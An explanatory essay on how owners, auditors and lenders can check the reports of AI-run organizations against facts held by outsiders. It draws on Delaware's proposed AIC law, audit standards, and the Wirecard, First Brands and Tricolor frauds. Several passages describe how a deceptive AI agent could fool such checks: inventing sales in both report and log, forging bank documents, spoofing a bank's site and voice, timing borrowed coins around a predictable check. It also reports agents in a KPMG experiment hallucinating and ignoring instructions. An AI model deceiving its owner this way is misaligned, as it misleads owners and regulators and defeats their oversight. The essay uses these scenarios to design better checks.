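# Which facts about an AI-run organization can be placed outside its control

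## What it takes to put a fact outside an organization's control

An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions and write most of the records, regardless of who legally owns it. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, placing orders or making payments, without a person approving each one. Owners, lenders, customers and regulators learn about such an organization largely from reports that its agents write.

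This problem is familiar from ordinary companies, where managers prepare the accounts by which shareholders judge the managers. Accountants compare those accounts with facts that someone else holds or records, such as the bank's figure for the balance or a customer's statement of what it owes. An anchor is a fact that a party outside the organization's control holds or records, and that others can use to check the organization's reports. Facts vary in how well they serve as anchors, and some cannot be anchors at all.

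### AI-run organizations in late 2026

The documented examples of AI-run organizations are small, and people are closely involved in them. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna sets prices and hires staff for a shop called Andon Market (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

Since May 2026 an agent can also set up a company in any US state, open a checking account for it, issue a corporate card and send a first invoice, all in one chat conversation. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi 2026) announced the service for Meow, a firm that sells business bank accounts. The announcement is an advertisement, and the service is more limited than its headline suggests, because by default the agent cannot move money alone. The owner switches wire transfers and ACH payments (ordinary US bank transfers) on or off, and sets a daily cap and a limit per transaction.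 Meow records the agent's actions in the same audit log as human actions. An owner can presumably loosen these limits a good deal, but Arvanaghi does not say how far.

In the "zero-person company" experiment by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Amsterdam, five agents took executive roles and had to choose a business. The chief executive agent settled on a webshop for personalized AI art in consultation with a human supervisory board, which monitored and coached the agents, so the company had people in it from the beginning. Sander Klous, a professor of AI and audit at the university and a KPMG partner, says that agents in human roles such as chief financial officer tended to drift off and hallucinate, and sometimes ignored their instructions completely or stopped working. The researchers then mapped the work processes in detail and gave agents small tasks within them. Klous says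 this works much better, though KPMG publishes no error rates for either arrangement. A finance agent that hallucinates can put false entries in the books without intending to deceive anyone, so there is reason for outside checks even if agents are honest.

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, may go further and let an AI agent be the legal manager of a company. The plan became widely known in July through *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). Both writers advocate the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, would chair the committee that admits applicants, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the partnership behind it. They argue that agents will trade regardless of the law, that a ban would push the activity offshore, and that a recognized legal form gives courts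 a defined target for damages. Their "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, would have a single owner (the "member") and an AI agent as manager. It could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test with a time limit. The program would run for 30 months and each test for at most 24.

These provisions are still only proposed. The text, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is a draft of 2 June with the sponsor's name left blank. On 19 November Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced it. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm review of 30 November, the bill is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. It would then need the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house. The bill also has opponents in Washington. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to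 Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He said he worried that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told reporters for WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that he sees no overall plan for dealing with the fallout. Patibanda-Sanchez has answered that the state wants to define who is liable.

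### Steps that still need a person or a legal owner

Outside Delaware's proposal, an AI-run organization today is an ordinary company or other legal entity that has handed its operations to software. Long-standing rules determine whether it must honor a contract its agent signs. Delaware agency law, according to The Innovation Attorney, binds a company to an agent's contract only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. Agents' internal titles do not change this. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes a model organization with a "CEO agent" at the top but leaves binding decisions, legal accountability and the final acceptance of risk with human officers or the legal entity.

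Even the Delaware draft, which gives agents more than any existing arrangement described above, keeps several steps out of their hands:

- The future member signs the certificate of formation, affirms under penalty of perjury that it is accurate, and pays in the starting capital.
- Applicants to the test must be Delaware entities, and one AIC cannot own another, so a conventional company stands behind each AIC. That company names a living person to act for it.
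- Each AIC needs a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The firm must serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, and one of its officers or managers must generally be present in its Delaware office during business hours.
- If the AI manager drops out, the member runs the company until it designates a new agent, for which it has 30 days.
- The member winds the company up at the end.

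It is unclear who can sue on the company's behalf. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a company that can sue at the agent's direction, but § 81-702 of the draft lets only the member start an action to enforce the company's rights. AICs are barred from banking. The agent decides everything else, including whether to pay money out to the owner, though the owner can also make that decision alone.

Most of the reserved steps leave a record with an outsider, such as the state's filing office or a bank, but daily business does so only when it happens to involve one.

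### Checking a report against its writer's own records

The draft relies on a log for daily business. The manager "must document any action the manager takes in a signed record", and the owner must keep the records for at least two years after the test and show them to the state on request. The draft exempts the records the state collects from public disclosure. A signature can show which agent wrote an entry, but not that the recorded action happened, and the draft doesn't require a bank, auditor or other outsider to keep a parallel record. Fasken asks how anyone can verify compliance with confidence if the agent can influence the evidence.

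Suppose an agent reports 40 sales for a week and its log lists 40 sales. If the sales took place, report and log agree. If the agent invented six of them and wrote the invention into both, report and log agree just as well. How far the agreement should move a reader's belief depends on a ratio:

P(agreement, if the report is true) / P(agreement, if the report is false)

When one party controls both documents, the ratio can be close to 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's belief. If the card company's list of payments replaces the log, the denominator falls to the chance that the card company made the same mistake or joined in the deception. That chance is usually small, so a match is strong evidence.

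Records kept inside the organization still have some use. An agent that miscopies a figure will often contradict itself somewhere, and a false story gets harder to keep consistent as more agents write parts of it. Organizations can build on this by dividing the work. Brömme proposes that the agents who keep the evidence report to a different executive than the agents who run the business. He concedes that the evidence is weaker when operations, logging, keys and audit all sit in one trust domain, meaning systems that the same party could alter. He treats an audit agent's finding as another claim that needs checking. In a consensus report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that companies building the most advanced models increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may therefore struggle to verify the oversight itself.

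### The audit rule on independent evidence

The Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on audit evidence, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), counts both a company's accounting records and information from other sources as evidence. Under *AS 1105*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal company sources alone. ISA 500 has the same rule, and PakAccountants' study guide *ISA 500* adds that evidence is also more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly and when it is in documentary form.

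The American wording describes a source that is both independent and knowledgeable, and both conditions matter. A courier is independent of the shop that sends a parcel and knows that it arrived, but not what was inside. A supplier with the same owner as the shop may know exactly what was inside but is not independent. Even a source that meets both conditions is only "more reliable", since outsiders make mistakes and some can be bribed.

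How evidence reaches the auditor also matters. A bank statement sent to the auditor by the bank is stronger evidence than one forwarded by the company, because the company could have altered its copy. The PCAOB's guidance, as reported in Accounting Today's *PCAOB offers guidance on using audit evidence from outside sources*, contrasts a published interest rate, which the auditor can look up at the source, with insurance claims data that the auditor may have to extract from the audited company's own system. How far the auditor can rely on the claims data then also depends on the company's controls over it.

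A newer paragraph of the standard, .10A, makes this a duty. When a company gives its auditor electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor should evaluate whether that information is reliable, beginning with where the company got it (PCAOB 2025). The duty applies to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, according to *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), from the Wisconsin accountants' institute (WICPA). I would not treat this as a formality for an organization whose agents handle every incoming file, because an agent that can read a PDF from the bank can usually produce one that looks the same.

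### Three ways to place a fact outside

**Custody** means that an outside party holds the asset itself, so the organization can move it only through that party. When a house buyer's deposit is in escrow, for example, neither buyer nor seller can spend it until the escrow agent releases it. Custody both restrains the organization and informs others, who can ask the holder how much there is.

An **independent record** is an entry that an outside party writes from its own observation when an event passes through it. For example, a telephone company lists each call on an itemized bill because the call crossed its network. The caller can keep a call off the bill only by using another phone. In this role, the company holds nothing of value and does not approve the calls. It knows only that they took place, when, and for how long.

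A **deposited copy** is a copy of an inside record that the organization hands to an outsider. A songwriter who leaves a dated manuscript with a notary can show years later what the song looked like on that day, but the notary cannot say whether the songwriter stole the tune. An organization can instead deposit a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. The outsider keeps the number and never needs to see the file. Anyone who later receives the file can compute the number again and compare. According to Brömme, this supports the claims that the record still matches what the organization deposited and that the deposit existed no later than a certain time, but gives no assurance that the record was true when the organization wrote it. Much of what Delaware's filing office does is of this kind. Under the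 Delaware General Assembly draft, the Secretary of State records the date and time of each filing, and would do so even if the filing contained a false statement of purpose.

### Occurrence and completeness

Records can include false entries or leave out real events, and auditors have a term for being free of each fault. ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from Kenya's accountancy institute, uses "occurrence" to mean that a recorded event took place and belongs to the organization and the period in question. "Completeness" means that no event went unrecorded. Invented sales violate occurrence, and hidden debts violate completeness.

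Occurrence and completeness need opposite tests. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the company's books and looks for each one in the outside record. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the outside record and looks for each entry in the books. Doing only one of these tests can miss the fault. If a company makes 100 sales and reports only 90, all 90 will appear in the card company's records, and the auditor will find the missing ten only by checking those records against the books.

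Completeness is the harder property to establish because outsiders can confirm it only for the events they see. Suppose a restaurant accepts cards and cash. The card company's list can show that every card payment in the books occurred and that none is missing. The list does not cover cash, so an owner who wants to hide income will hide it there. Deposited copies do not help, because an organization can leave an event out of its log before it computes the fingerprint.

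### Four questions for each kind of fact

Whether a particular fact can serve as an anchor comes down to four questions.

1. Does an outsider hold the thing, or only a record of it?
2. Who writes the first record? If the organization writes it and the outsider copies it, the outsider has a deposited copy, however official it looks.
3. Can the organization act without passing through that outsider? If it can, the outside record may be accurate and still miss the event that matters.
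4. What would the outsider not see?

The capital requirement in the Delaware draft is a useful test case because the owner's liability depends on it. An owner who keeps the AIC "adequately capitalized" is generally not liable for what the agent does, short of fraud, willful violation of law or business outside the company's stated purpose. One of the five conditions for adequate capital is that cash and cash equivalents (safe securities that convert quickly into cash) at least equal a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. If the company keeps that minimum in a bank account, the bank holds the money and makes the first record of every transaction, and the agent cannot spend the balance without the bank. An official can then check the balance directly with the bank, without relying on the agent's own report.

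The bank does not see what the company owes to everyone else. Another of the five conditions requires total assets to exceed total liabilities plus the minimum. Those liabilities include contingent ones, which fall due only if something happens, such as a customer winning a lawsuit. A third condition requires the company to be able to pay its debts as they come due. The figures for these two conditions come mostly from the agent's own books and its own estimate of how the lawsuit will go.

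## Cash and securities in the Wirecard case

A bank balance is the easiest fact in a set of accounts to place outside the organization's control, because a deposit is a debt the bank owes. When a shop deposits €100, the bank owes the shop €100 and records that debt as the shop's balance. The shop can't change the bank's record by writing a different figure in its own books. The bank also has a reason to keep its record accurate, since it may have to pay out the difference if it credits a customer with too much.

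Shares and bonds work in much the same way. Most listed securities now exist as electronic entries at a central depository, an institution that records how many of each security its member banks and brokers hold. A company that owns 10,000 shares usually holds them through one of those members, its custodian. The depository's books may show only that the custodian holds two million of the shares for all its clients combined. Only the custodian can then confirm the 10,000, though the depository can confirm that the custodian has enough shares to cover the holdings it reports to its clients.

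Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in bank deposits that probably never existed. Its auditor approved the accounts for years without asking the bank to confirm the balance.

### What EY accepted as evidence

Wirecard processed card payments for merchants. Where it had no license, it claimed to work through partner companies, mainly three firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, for instance when a card payment had to be reversed, and put up cash as security. A trustee was supposed to hold that cash in escrow accounts at a bank. The partners supposedly paid most of what they owed Wirecard into the same accounts, so the balances were evidence of both its cash and its revenue.

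Wirecard's escrow cash was said to be held at OCBC in Singapore. From 2016 to 2018, Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not check with OCBC and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). EY has said that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. But those laws protect the customer, who can normally waive them, so EY could have asked the trustee to authorize OCBC to reply.

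EY had an early warning. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that EY wrote to the trustee's firm in February and March 2016 to ask for the balances, and the trustee at first said he held no money. Wirecard's managers scrambled for an explanation, and he then confirmed that he did hold it. After two opposite answers from the trustee, the obvious next step was to ask a different source.

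Christian Orth, an EY partner, told a German parliamentary committee that for years the auditors did not ask for bank statements on the trust accounts. He maintained that relying on the trustees followed the auditing rules (Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*). Martin Wambach, the committee's special investigator, was more critical of EY's work, finding that the 2018 audit appeared to have validated the revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partners and the trustee (The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*).

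Wirecard's bookkeeping made those confirmations look more reliable than they were. Instead of recording individual payments into the escrow accounts, its accountants waited each quarter for the trustee's letter and then booked one sum that brought the books up to the balance in it. KPMG found no discrepancy between the amounts booked and the balances the trustee confirmed to EY, but the two were almost certain to match because Wirecard had copied the trustee's figures into its books.

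### What KPMG could not verify

After press allegations about invented customers, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October 2019 to investigate the years 2016 to 2018. In its report of 27 April 2020, KPMG called account statements or confirmations from the bank "absolutely necessary", but it had received none for those three years. The trustee had ended his relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered requests.

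Around €1 billion in payments into the accounts over three years had no bank evidence. The later figure of €1.9 billion is a balance, not a total of payments. Bank statements did support another €85 million that two of the partners had paid to Wirecard companies, but those statements came from Wirecard Bank, which belonged to the group.

By then the money had supposedly moved. On the old trustee's recommendation Wirecard had appointed a law firm as the new one, and the balances were now said to be at two other banks. KPMG asked for proof that anyone had checked the new trustee's reliability and got nothing. What it did get came in stages:

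- In February and March 2020 it received electronic copies of account statements from both banks. They were in the new trustee's name and did not mention Wirecard.
- On 4 March an employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG orally that the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard.
- EY then passed on scans of confirmations dated 16 and 17 March, which named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money.

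KPMG noticed that the confirmed balances of two accounts were each €1,000 lower than the account statements implied. It was told that the new trustee had deposited €1,000 of its own to open each account, and that the bank left this money out of the confirmation because it did not belong to Wirecard. The explanation is sensible, but explaining a difference proves little when the statements, the confirmation and the explanation may all come from people with the same interest.

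KPMG had asked for confirmations sent directly to it by the "neutral" departments that handle such inquiries at each bank, which would have been better evidence than the scans. These had not arrived, which KPMG attributed to the spread of the coronavirus, so it declined to judge whether the scans were reliable. It concluded that it could not say whether the revenue was real.

One of KPMG's tests went well for Wirecard. The firm received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 from a platform that Wirecard ran, and compared the totals with the partners' settlement statements. The differences ranged from 0% to 0.017%. KPMG said that this work was unfinished and that it still planned to match the settlements to payments into the trust accounts and to ask a sample of merchants. In September 2026 the presiding judge in the Munich fraud trial, Markus Födisch, said that the court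 had found no indication that the partner business existed at all (Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*). If he is right, the totals matched almost exactly even though the transactions never took place. An AI agent could easily produce such a file, so the number of records in it is not good evidence that the transactions are real.

On 28 April, Wirecard announced that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery (Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020)). On 3 May, it also claimed that the revenue for 2016 to 2018 had been verified to the standard of an annual audit, citing evidence that included balance confirmations from partners and trustees (Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020)). KPMG had called the same evidence insufficient for its purposes.

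Wirecard's former head of accounting has admitted forging documents that KPMG asked for, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). The documents concerned a €50 million payment purportedly made from one of the escrow accounts in 2018. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

### How the banks' answer ended it

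Orth testified that the "fire alarm" went off for him early in 2020, when EY learned that the accounts had moved to the Philippines. EY asked Wirecard to transfer €440 million out of them in four tranches. The transfers never came, for one reason after another. Asking for them was a better test than asking for another bank letter, because a forger can write a letter without having the money but needs €440 million to make the transfers.

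EY then took the certificates to senior managers at the banks. The chief executive of the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI) told Reuters that he heard of the matter on 15 June 2020, when EY asked whether the certificates were real. He said it was "very clear" that his bank's certificate was spurious (BusinessWorld's *Very clear Wirecard deposit certificate was ‘spurious’, BPI CEO says*). EY informed Germany's financial regulator and Wirecard's supervisory board the same day.

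On 18 June, Wirecard announced in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that EY had not found sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in cash balances, about a quarter of its balance sheet. It added that lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if it had no certified accounts by the next day. On 19 June the other bank, BDO Unibank (2020), wrote to the Philippine Stock Exchange that Wirecard was not a client and that the document identifying it as one was falsified and carried forged signatures. Two days later the governor of the Philippine central bank said that, according to an initial report, no money had entered the country (DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*). On 22 June, Wirecard's board conceded a "prevailing likelihood" that the balances did not exist (*Statement of the Management Board about the current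 situation of the Company*, 2020). Wirecard was insolvent before the end of the month.

Courts are still deciding who was responsible. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says that the partner business was real and that others diverted its profits without his knowledge. The verdict on him and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

### A real outsider, reached by an independent route

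EY had letters from outsiders, but for years it had no answer from the bank that would have owed the money. The trustee could state a balance, but he was not the debtor, and his statement was reliable only if he was honest. The bank had a strong interest in denying a debt of €1.9 billion that it did not owe.

The Philippine certificates carried real banks' names but were worthless, because a bank's employees do not all share its interests. BPI said that a "very junior officer" appeared to have had a hand in its document (Inquirer's *BPI, BDO*). The central bank governor, citing a report from BDO, said that one of that bank's marketing officers had fabricated a certificate addressed to EY (Philippine News Agency's *BSP probes involvement of PH banks in alleged fraud*). An inquiry sent to the wrong employee could have produced a false answer on the bank's own letterhead, so KPMG's demand for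 the department responsible for such inquiries had a practical purpose.

The outside party has to be real, and the checker has to reach it by a route the organization does not control, including the phone number, the web link, the name of the contact and the person who makes the introduction. Wirecard needed helpers in several countries to support its story. An AI agent trying to deceive its owner might need only a web address that resembles a bank's, a copied login page and a synthetic voice to answer the phone. A checker can avoid most of this by taking the bank's contact details from the banking regulator's list of licensed banks and never from the organization's files.

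### The confirmation rule now in force

PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) now governs much of this route for auditors of American listed companies, and applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It defines a confirmation as a direct written answer from a third party to a request from the auditor. The previous standard required confirmation of receivables, the sums that customers owe, but not of cash. The board's chair, Erica Williams, said that this made no sense, though most auditors confirmed cash anyway (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*).

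The duty covers receivables and any cash and cash equivalents that third parties hold. It does not cover shares or long-dated bonds, though the standard names investments among the things a confirmation can help to prove. The auditor need not write to every bank. When choosing which balances to check, the auditor should consider how the company manages its cash and the substance of its dealings with third parties.

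The auditor controls the request, choosing the items, sending the request directly to the confirming party and receiving the answer directly. If the bank replies to anyone else, the auditor should ask it to send the reply again. The auditor should also consider whether the confirming party has a motive to mislead, and treat a reply from an unexpected address as a sign of interception. An oral answer alone does not count, so the branch employee's assurance of 4 March would not have qualified. The messages may go through an electronic platform unless the company could override the platform's safeguards.

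The standard also lets the auditor send a blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance itself instead of agreeing to a figure the auditor has supplied. Blank forms may draw fewer replies, but the evidence may be more reliable, because a clerk who ticks "agreed" beside €1.9 billion may not have looked anything up.

Instead of using the letter, the auditor may read the balance directly in the bank's own records, for example through a read-only login. The auditor must look at the records personally, so a screenshot from the company does not qualify, and neither, on any sensible reading, does a screen that the company's agent shares during a call. The standard also lists viewing the account on the bank's secure website as an example of what to do when a bank fails to answer or its answer looks unreliable. If experience shows that customers don't reply, the auditor may use indirect evidence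 for receivables, but the rule has no such exception for cash. If the auditor uses neither the letter nor direct access for cash that carries a significant risk of misstatement, they must tell the company's audit committee.

AS 2310 might not have exposed Wirecard even if it had applied to a German audit. It calls for a "knowledgeable external source", not necessarily a bank, and an auditor might have accepted a trustee who claimed to hold the money. Much would have depended on how seriously the auditor took the trustee's change of story in 2016.

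### Coins that an agent holds with its own keys

An agent that can open a bank account can also hold money without a bank. On a cryptocurrency network such as Bitcoin, coins belong to an address, and anyone with its private key, a long secret number, can sign a transfer out of it. Thousands of computers check the signature and add the transfer to a public ledger. Anyone can look up the balance, and the agent can change it only by making real transfers.

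The ledger is therefore a very good independent record, but only the holder of the key has custody. A bank can refuse a payment or freeze an account on a court's order, whereas the network carries out any transfer with a valid signature. AS 2310's duty to confirm cash wouldn't cover such coins either, because it applies to balances that third parties hold.

The ledger also does not show who controls the key. Suppose an agent reports that it owns an address with 500 coins. The address is public, so the agent could have picked a stranger's. A checker can test the claim by writing a sentence nobody could have predicted and asking the agent to sign it with the key. A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed the sentence, but that may be the agent or a friend doing it a favor. It also can't prove that the agent has the only copy of the key.

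The ledger also doesn't show what the organization owes against the coins. Crypto exchanges, which hold coins for customers, have tried to address this with "proof of reserves". The exchange shows that it controls coins worth R and publishes a total L of what it owes customers, and R should be at least L. To let customers check L, it computes a fingerprint of each customer's balance, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one is left, which it publishes. It also adds up the balances at each step. A customer can then confirm that their balance is included in L using only a few numbers from the exchange, about 20 if there are a million customers.

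An exchange that wants L to look smaller can leave customers out, and only the omitted customers can notice. If each customer checks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that nobody notices k omissions is

(1 − p)^k

If 1% of customers check, 500 omissions go unnoticed less than 1% of the time, but 50 go unnoticed about 60% of the time. An exchange could further reduce its chance of being caught by omitting accounts it knows are dormant. A bank loan to the exchange isn't a customer balance, so it isn't included in the tree.

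An agent that knows the checker will look at noon on 31 December can also borrow 1,000 coins that morning and return them in the evening. A checker who reads the ledger for the whole month will see the coins arrive and leave, but not the loan agreement. Checking at times the agent can't predict makes this expensive, because the agent would have to keep the coins on loan. The same precaution applies to bank balances and to test transfers like the one EY requested.

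An owner who wants to do more than see the balance can have the coins put at an address that requires two signatures, with an outside firm holding one of the keys. The agent then can't move the coins alone, so the arrangement is again a form of custody.

### What a confirmed balance leaves open

Even a genuine confirmation doesn't show what the organization owes to others, and the capital test in the Delaware draft has the same gap. Under AS 2310, the auditor should consider asking the same bank about loans, credit lines and guarantees, but this helps only if that bank is the lender.

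The money may also exist but not be free to spend. KPMG raised this problem with Wirecard's escrow accounts, assuming they existed. The cash was security for the partners' losses, and in 2016 Wirecard would have needed a partner's consent to withdraw it, so KPMG doubted that it belonged under "cash". A bank may not know that a customer has promised its money as security. It may also not know what a payment was for. It can see that €40,000 went to a consulting firm, but not whether the firm did any consulting.

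A bank confirmation is a strong test of an account on the organization's list but a weak test of whether the list is complete, because there may be accounts at banks that nobody asked. An agent that can open an account during a chat can make the list out of date within the hour. If the agent funds the new account from a known one, the transfer will appear on the known bank's statement, and a checker can follow it. If customers pay directly into the new account, the known bank has no record of the payments, and the checker has to learn of the account from the customers.

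## Contracts and receivables pledged more than once

Each party to a contract normally keeps a copy, so a record exists outside the organization from the day the contract begins. If a bakery agrees to supply a café with 200 loaves a week and later denies it, the café can show its copy, signed by the bakery.

The café's copy proves that its own contract exists, but it doesn't show whether the bakery has promised the same loaves to someone else, such as a hotel. To rule that out, a checker would need an answer from everyone who might hold another contract, and usually only the bakery can say who they are.

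The hotel would probably tell the truth if somebody asked, but nobody knows to ask. A side letter, a separate agreement that changes the terms of a main contract, raises a different difficulty. Suppose a manufacturer books a €1 million sale and privately promises to take back whatever the customer can't sell. The customer has a copy of the promise but may have agreed to keep quiet. If an auditor asks the customer only whether it bought €1 million of goods, it can say yes without lying. The auditor also has to ask about return rights, and then depends on the customer's honesty.

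### What First Brands allegedly sold and pledged

First Brands, an American car parts supplier, reported about $5 billion in annual sales. When it filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, it declared $12 million in cash and over $9 billion in liabilities, according to *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026). Much of its money came from factoring, the sale of customers' unpaid invoices at a discount for immediate cash. The buyer, called a factor, is supposed to receive what the customers pay.

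Prosecutors allege that employees, directed by the founder Patrick James and his brother Edward, sold factors invoices for sales that never happened, invoices with inflated amounts, and invoices already pledged elsewhere. Charles Moore, the restructuring specialist who took over as interim chief executive, said in an affidavit of 3 November 2025, reported by the trade-finance publication GTR, that an invoice to General Motors for about $180 reached the factor Katsumi as one for more than $9,000. He said changes to that invoice and others in the same package raised the total from $2.3 million to $11.2 million.

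On 1 December First Brands told the bankruptcy court that factors had bought invoices with a face value of about $3.0 billion, and that its investigators could not match about $2.5 billion of them to actual sales. These figures come from Stretto's *First Brands Seeks Court Approval for Reconciliation Procedures*, an AI-generated summary of the filing that carries a warning about possible errors. The summary gives no separate total for invoices sold twice.

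In the other alleged scheme, companies that Patrick James owned borrowed money to buy inventory from First Brands and pledged the inventory to their own lenders. According to the indictment, First Brands' senior lenders already had liens on that inventory (legal claims that let a lender take an asset if the borrower defaults), and it never left First Brands' balance sheet. Moore put the debt from double-pledged inventory at $2.3 billion, on top of at least $2.3 billion of receivables finance based in significant part on forged invoices.

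### Why each lender's papers looked sound

The lenders held different papers, and each set made sense alone:

- Factors had a purchase agreement and a line of data for each invoice.
- Senior lenders had liens on the company's assets and the financial statements they regularly asked for.
- Lenders to James's companies had a borrower that appeared to own the stock, and an assurance that nobody else had a claim on it.

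Nothing in one lender's papers referred to another lender's. The contracts could also be valid. Factoring agreements often state that the deal is a true sale, not a loan, and Texas law treats such a clause as conclusive unless there is fraud or intentional misrepresentation. But National Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* points out that the clause doesn't establish that the invoice existed, that the amount was right or that the seller had not already sold it.

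Martin De Luca, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, described how the false data got through. According to GTR's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud*, employees uploaded spreadsheets to an online platform, and the North American factors typically did not see the underlying invoices. First Brands also collected customers' payments itself and passed them on, so it could repay one factor with money raised from new factoring, and that factor would see its money arrive.

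If customers had paid the factors directly, selling an invoice twice would have been much harder to hide, because a customer pays an invoice only once and one of the two factors would not have been paid. Two investment entities are suing the factor Leucadia, claiming that its documents promised this kind of control over payments and that Leucadia never had it with First Brands. Jefferies, which owns Leucadia and is also a defendant, denies fraud.

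Witnesses told De Luca that European programs were stricter, with banks often extracting invoice data directly from the company's system. European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down after finding problems in the information they received. These refusals are better evidence than the testimony, some of which comes from First Brands' own executives, including its head for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who might prefer to blame the American programs.

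One factor, Raistone, claimed that First Brands had collected about $1.9 billion on sold invoices and kept it. When Raistone asked whether First Brands had received the money, the company's lawyers answered "We don't know", according to the financial news service Octus. If the later estimate of unmatched invoices is right, much of that money probably never came in, because no customer owed it.

### Tricolor's loans

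Tricolor sold used cars in the United States, mostly to buyers with poor credit, lent them the money to pay, and borrowed against those loans. By August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*. Prosecutors attribute the $800 million gap both to loans pledged to more than one lender and to near-worthless loans that staff altered to appear eligible, but they do not say how much came from each. When Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025, it owed its largest lenders more than $900 million.

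Each lender could compare the loan data it received with the terms of its own agreement, but two lenders would have had to compare their lists to find loans pledged to both. In a secretly recorded call that August, the chief executive, Daniel Chu, said there would be an issue "if they sent an auditor and they said, pull this up on your screen".

First Brands had a similar weak point. The data sent to Katsumi had the $9,000 figure, while the company's own records had the lower amount, and prosecutors say employees kept "bridge" files that set accurate financial results beside the manipulated ones. A lender with direct access to the company's system could have found the difference. That check is less useful against an AI-run organization, where the same agents may write both the internal records and the data sent to the lender. Asking the customer, here General Motors, what it owes would be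 a better check.

### Where the cases stand

The James brothers pleaded not guilty in February 2026, and the judge set their trial for 13 July (Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026)). In April they asked for a delay, and Patrick James's lawyers cited 7 million pages of evidence, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Former First Brands executives push for delay in criminal trial*. The case was still pending in September. Another former executive, Peter Andrew Brumbergs, has pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors.

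De Luca's interim report of April 2026 found "widespread fraud" against the factors, but it is an investigator's report, not a judgment. The investigation stopped before it was complete, and in June the judge refused to raise its budget from $7 million to $10 million (Bloomberg Law's *First Brand Examiner Loses Bid for More Funds in Fraud Probe* (2026)). James has responded that the report identifies no document showing that he did anything wrong or directed others to. On 1 September the judge converted the remaining First Brands bankruptcy cases to Chapter 7 liquidation. He has not decided the company's civil claims.

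The Tricolor prosecution is further along. The former finance chief, Jerome Kollar, and a finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, pleaded guilty in December 2025, and the former chief operating officer did so in June 2026 (Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*). Chu's trial is due to start on 25 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress* (2026). The judge has since excluded some of the evidence from searches of Chu's communications and allowed the rest (Cameron (2026), in *Ex-Tricolor CEO Gets Partial Win Over Device Searches*).

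### What a shared register adds

Lenders have long needed a way to learn of each other's claims. In the 1820s an English court heard *Dearle v Hall*, in which a man had sold the same income from a trust to several buyers in turn. The last buyer won because he alone had asked the trustees about earlier claims and notified them of his own. The rule gave buyers a reason to notify whoever owed the money, who could then tell later buyers about earlier sales.

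American states keep public registers for the same purpose. A lender that takes a security interest (a claim on a borrower's property) files a short notice in the state where the borrower is legally based, as does a factor that buys invoices. If two lenders claim the same asset, the first to file usually has priority. A lender therefore has good reason to file and to search the register before it lends, and the borrower can't keep a claim off the register by staying silent.

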